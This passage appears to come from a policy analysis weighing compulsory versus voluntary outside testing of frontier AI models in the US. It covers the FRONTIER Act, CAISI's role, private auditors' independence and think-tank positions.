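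Supporters of compulsory testing argue that voluntary testing penalises the companies that take part. A developer that submits its model may face delay and bad publicity, while a rival that refuses can launch at once. A legal duty would apply to both. Amodei was already asking for compulsory outside testing in June, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). David Sacks called the November version of Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. That criticism has some merit, since established developers can afford compliance more easily than newcomers. High thresholds like those in the FRONTIER Act would largely address it by exempting small companies.

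A more serious difficulty is that a law can require a company to hand over a model but can hardly make it cooperate beyond that. The most thorough tests have relied on engineers who explained how the safeguards worked and supplied special versions of the model. A reluctant company could comply with the law by providing only the ordinary version and answering questions slowly. A legal requirement would therefore secure a minimum level of cooperation from every developer it covered, but it might not produce the kind of access that OpenAI has given UK AISI.

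The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's supposedly voluntary measures already amount to licensing. If that is right, the choice is between informal pressure and a compulsory system with published rules and a right of appeal. Developers that dislike regulation might still prefer the compulsory system, because they could plan for it.

The Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, wants to keep the evaluator separate from any regulator. A company has less reason to hide a flaw from scientists who cannot fine it, and the scientists can change their methods without rewriting legal standards. The Great American draft would have made CAISI both a tester and the supervisor of auditors. Obernolte's later bills separate these roles by having CAISI test and the new Under Secretary license auditors and write the rules. Both offices would answer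 to the same Secretary, and the separation would be only as effective as the limits on what they could share with each other. If those limits were strict, the regulator might have to repeat tests that CAISI had already done.

Unlike the two institutes, private auditors can pay market salaries and employ staff whom a new president cannot dismiss. OpenAI already gives private testers nearly the same inside access as it gives UK AISI. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes independent AI audits, praised the FRONTIER Act's "strong auditing provisions" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

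The weakness of private auditing is that the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Anthropic's framework acknowledges that companies might look for the most lenient auditor, and suggests random assignment, pooled funding and a waiting period before auditors can take jobs with developers. The FRONTIER Act would have Congress's auditors report each year on whether the private auditors were independent. Private firms would also struggle with tests that need classified knowledge of weapons. Some political risk would remain, because the Secretary could remove the official who licenses the auditors without cause.

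There is also a case for passing no law at all. UK AISI grew to more than 100 technical staff and shifted its work from bias to security without waiting for Parliament, and a detailed statute could tie an institute to outdated risks. The House bill, for example, names seven kinds of attack on AI systems. But it also lets the director do anything else needed to carry out the centre's broad purposes, so a statute need not be rigid. Flexibility lets scientists take up a new kind of test quickly, but it also lets a minister stop one just as quickly.
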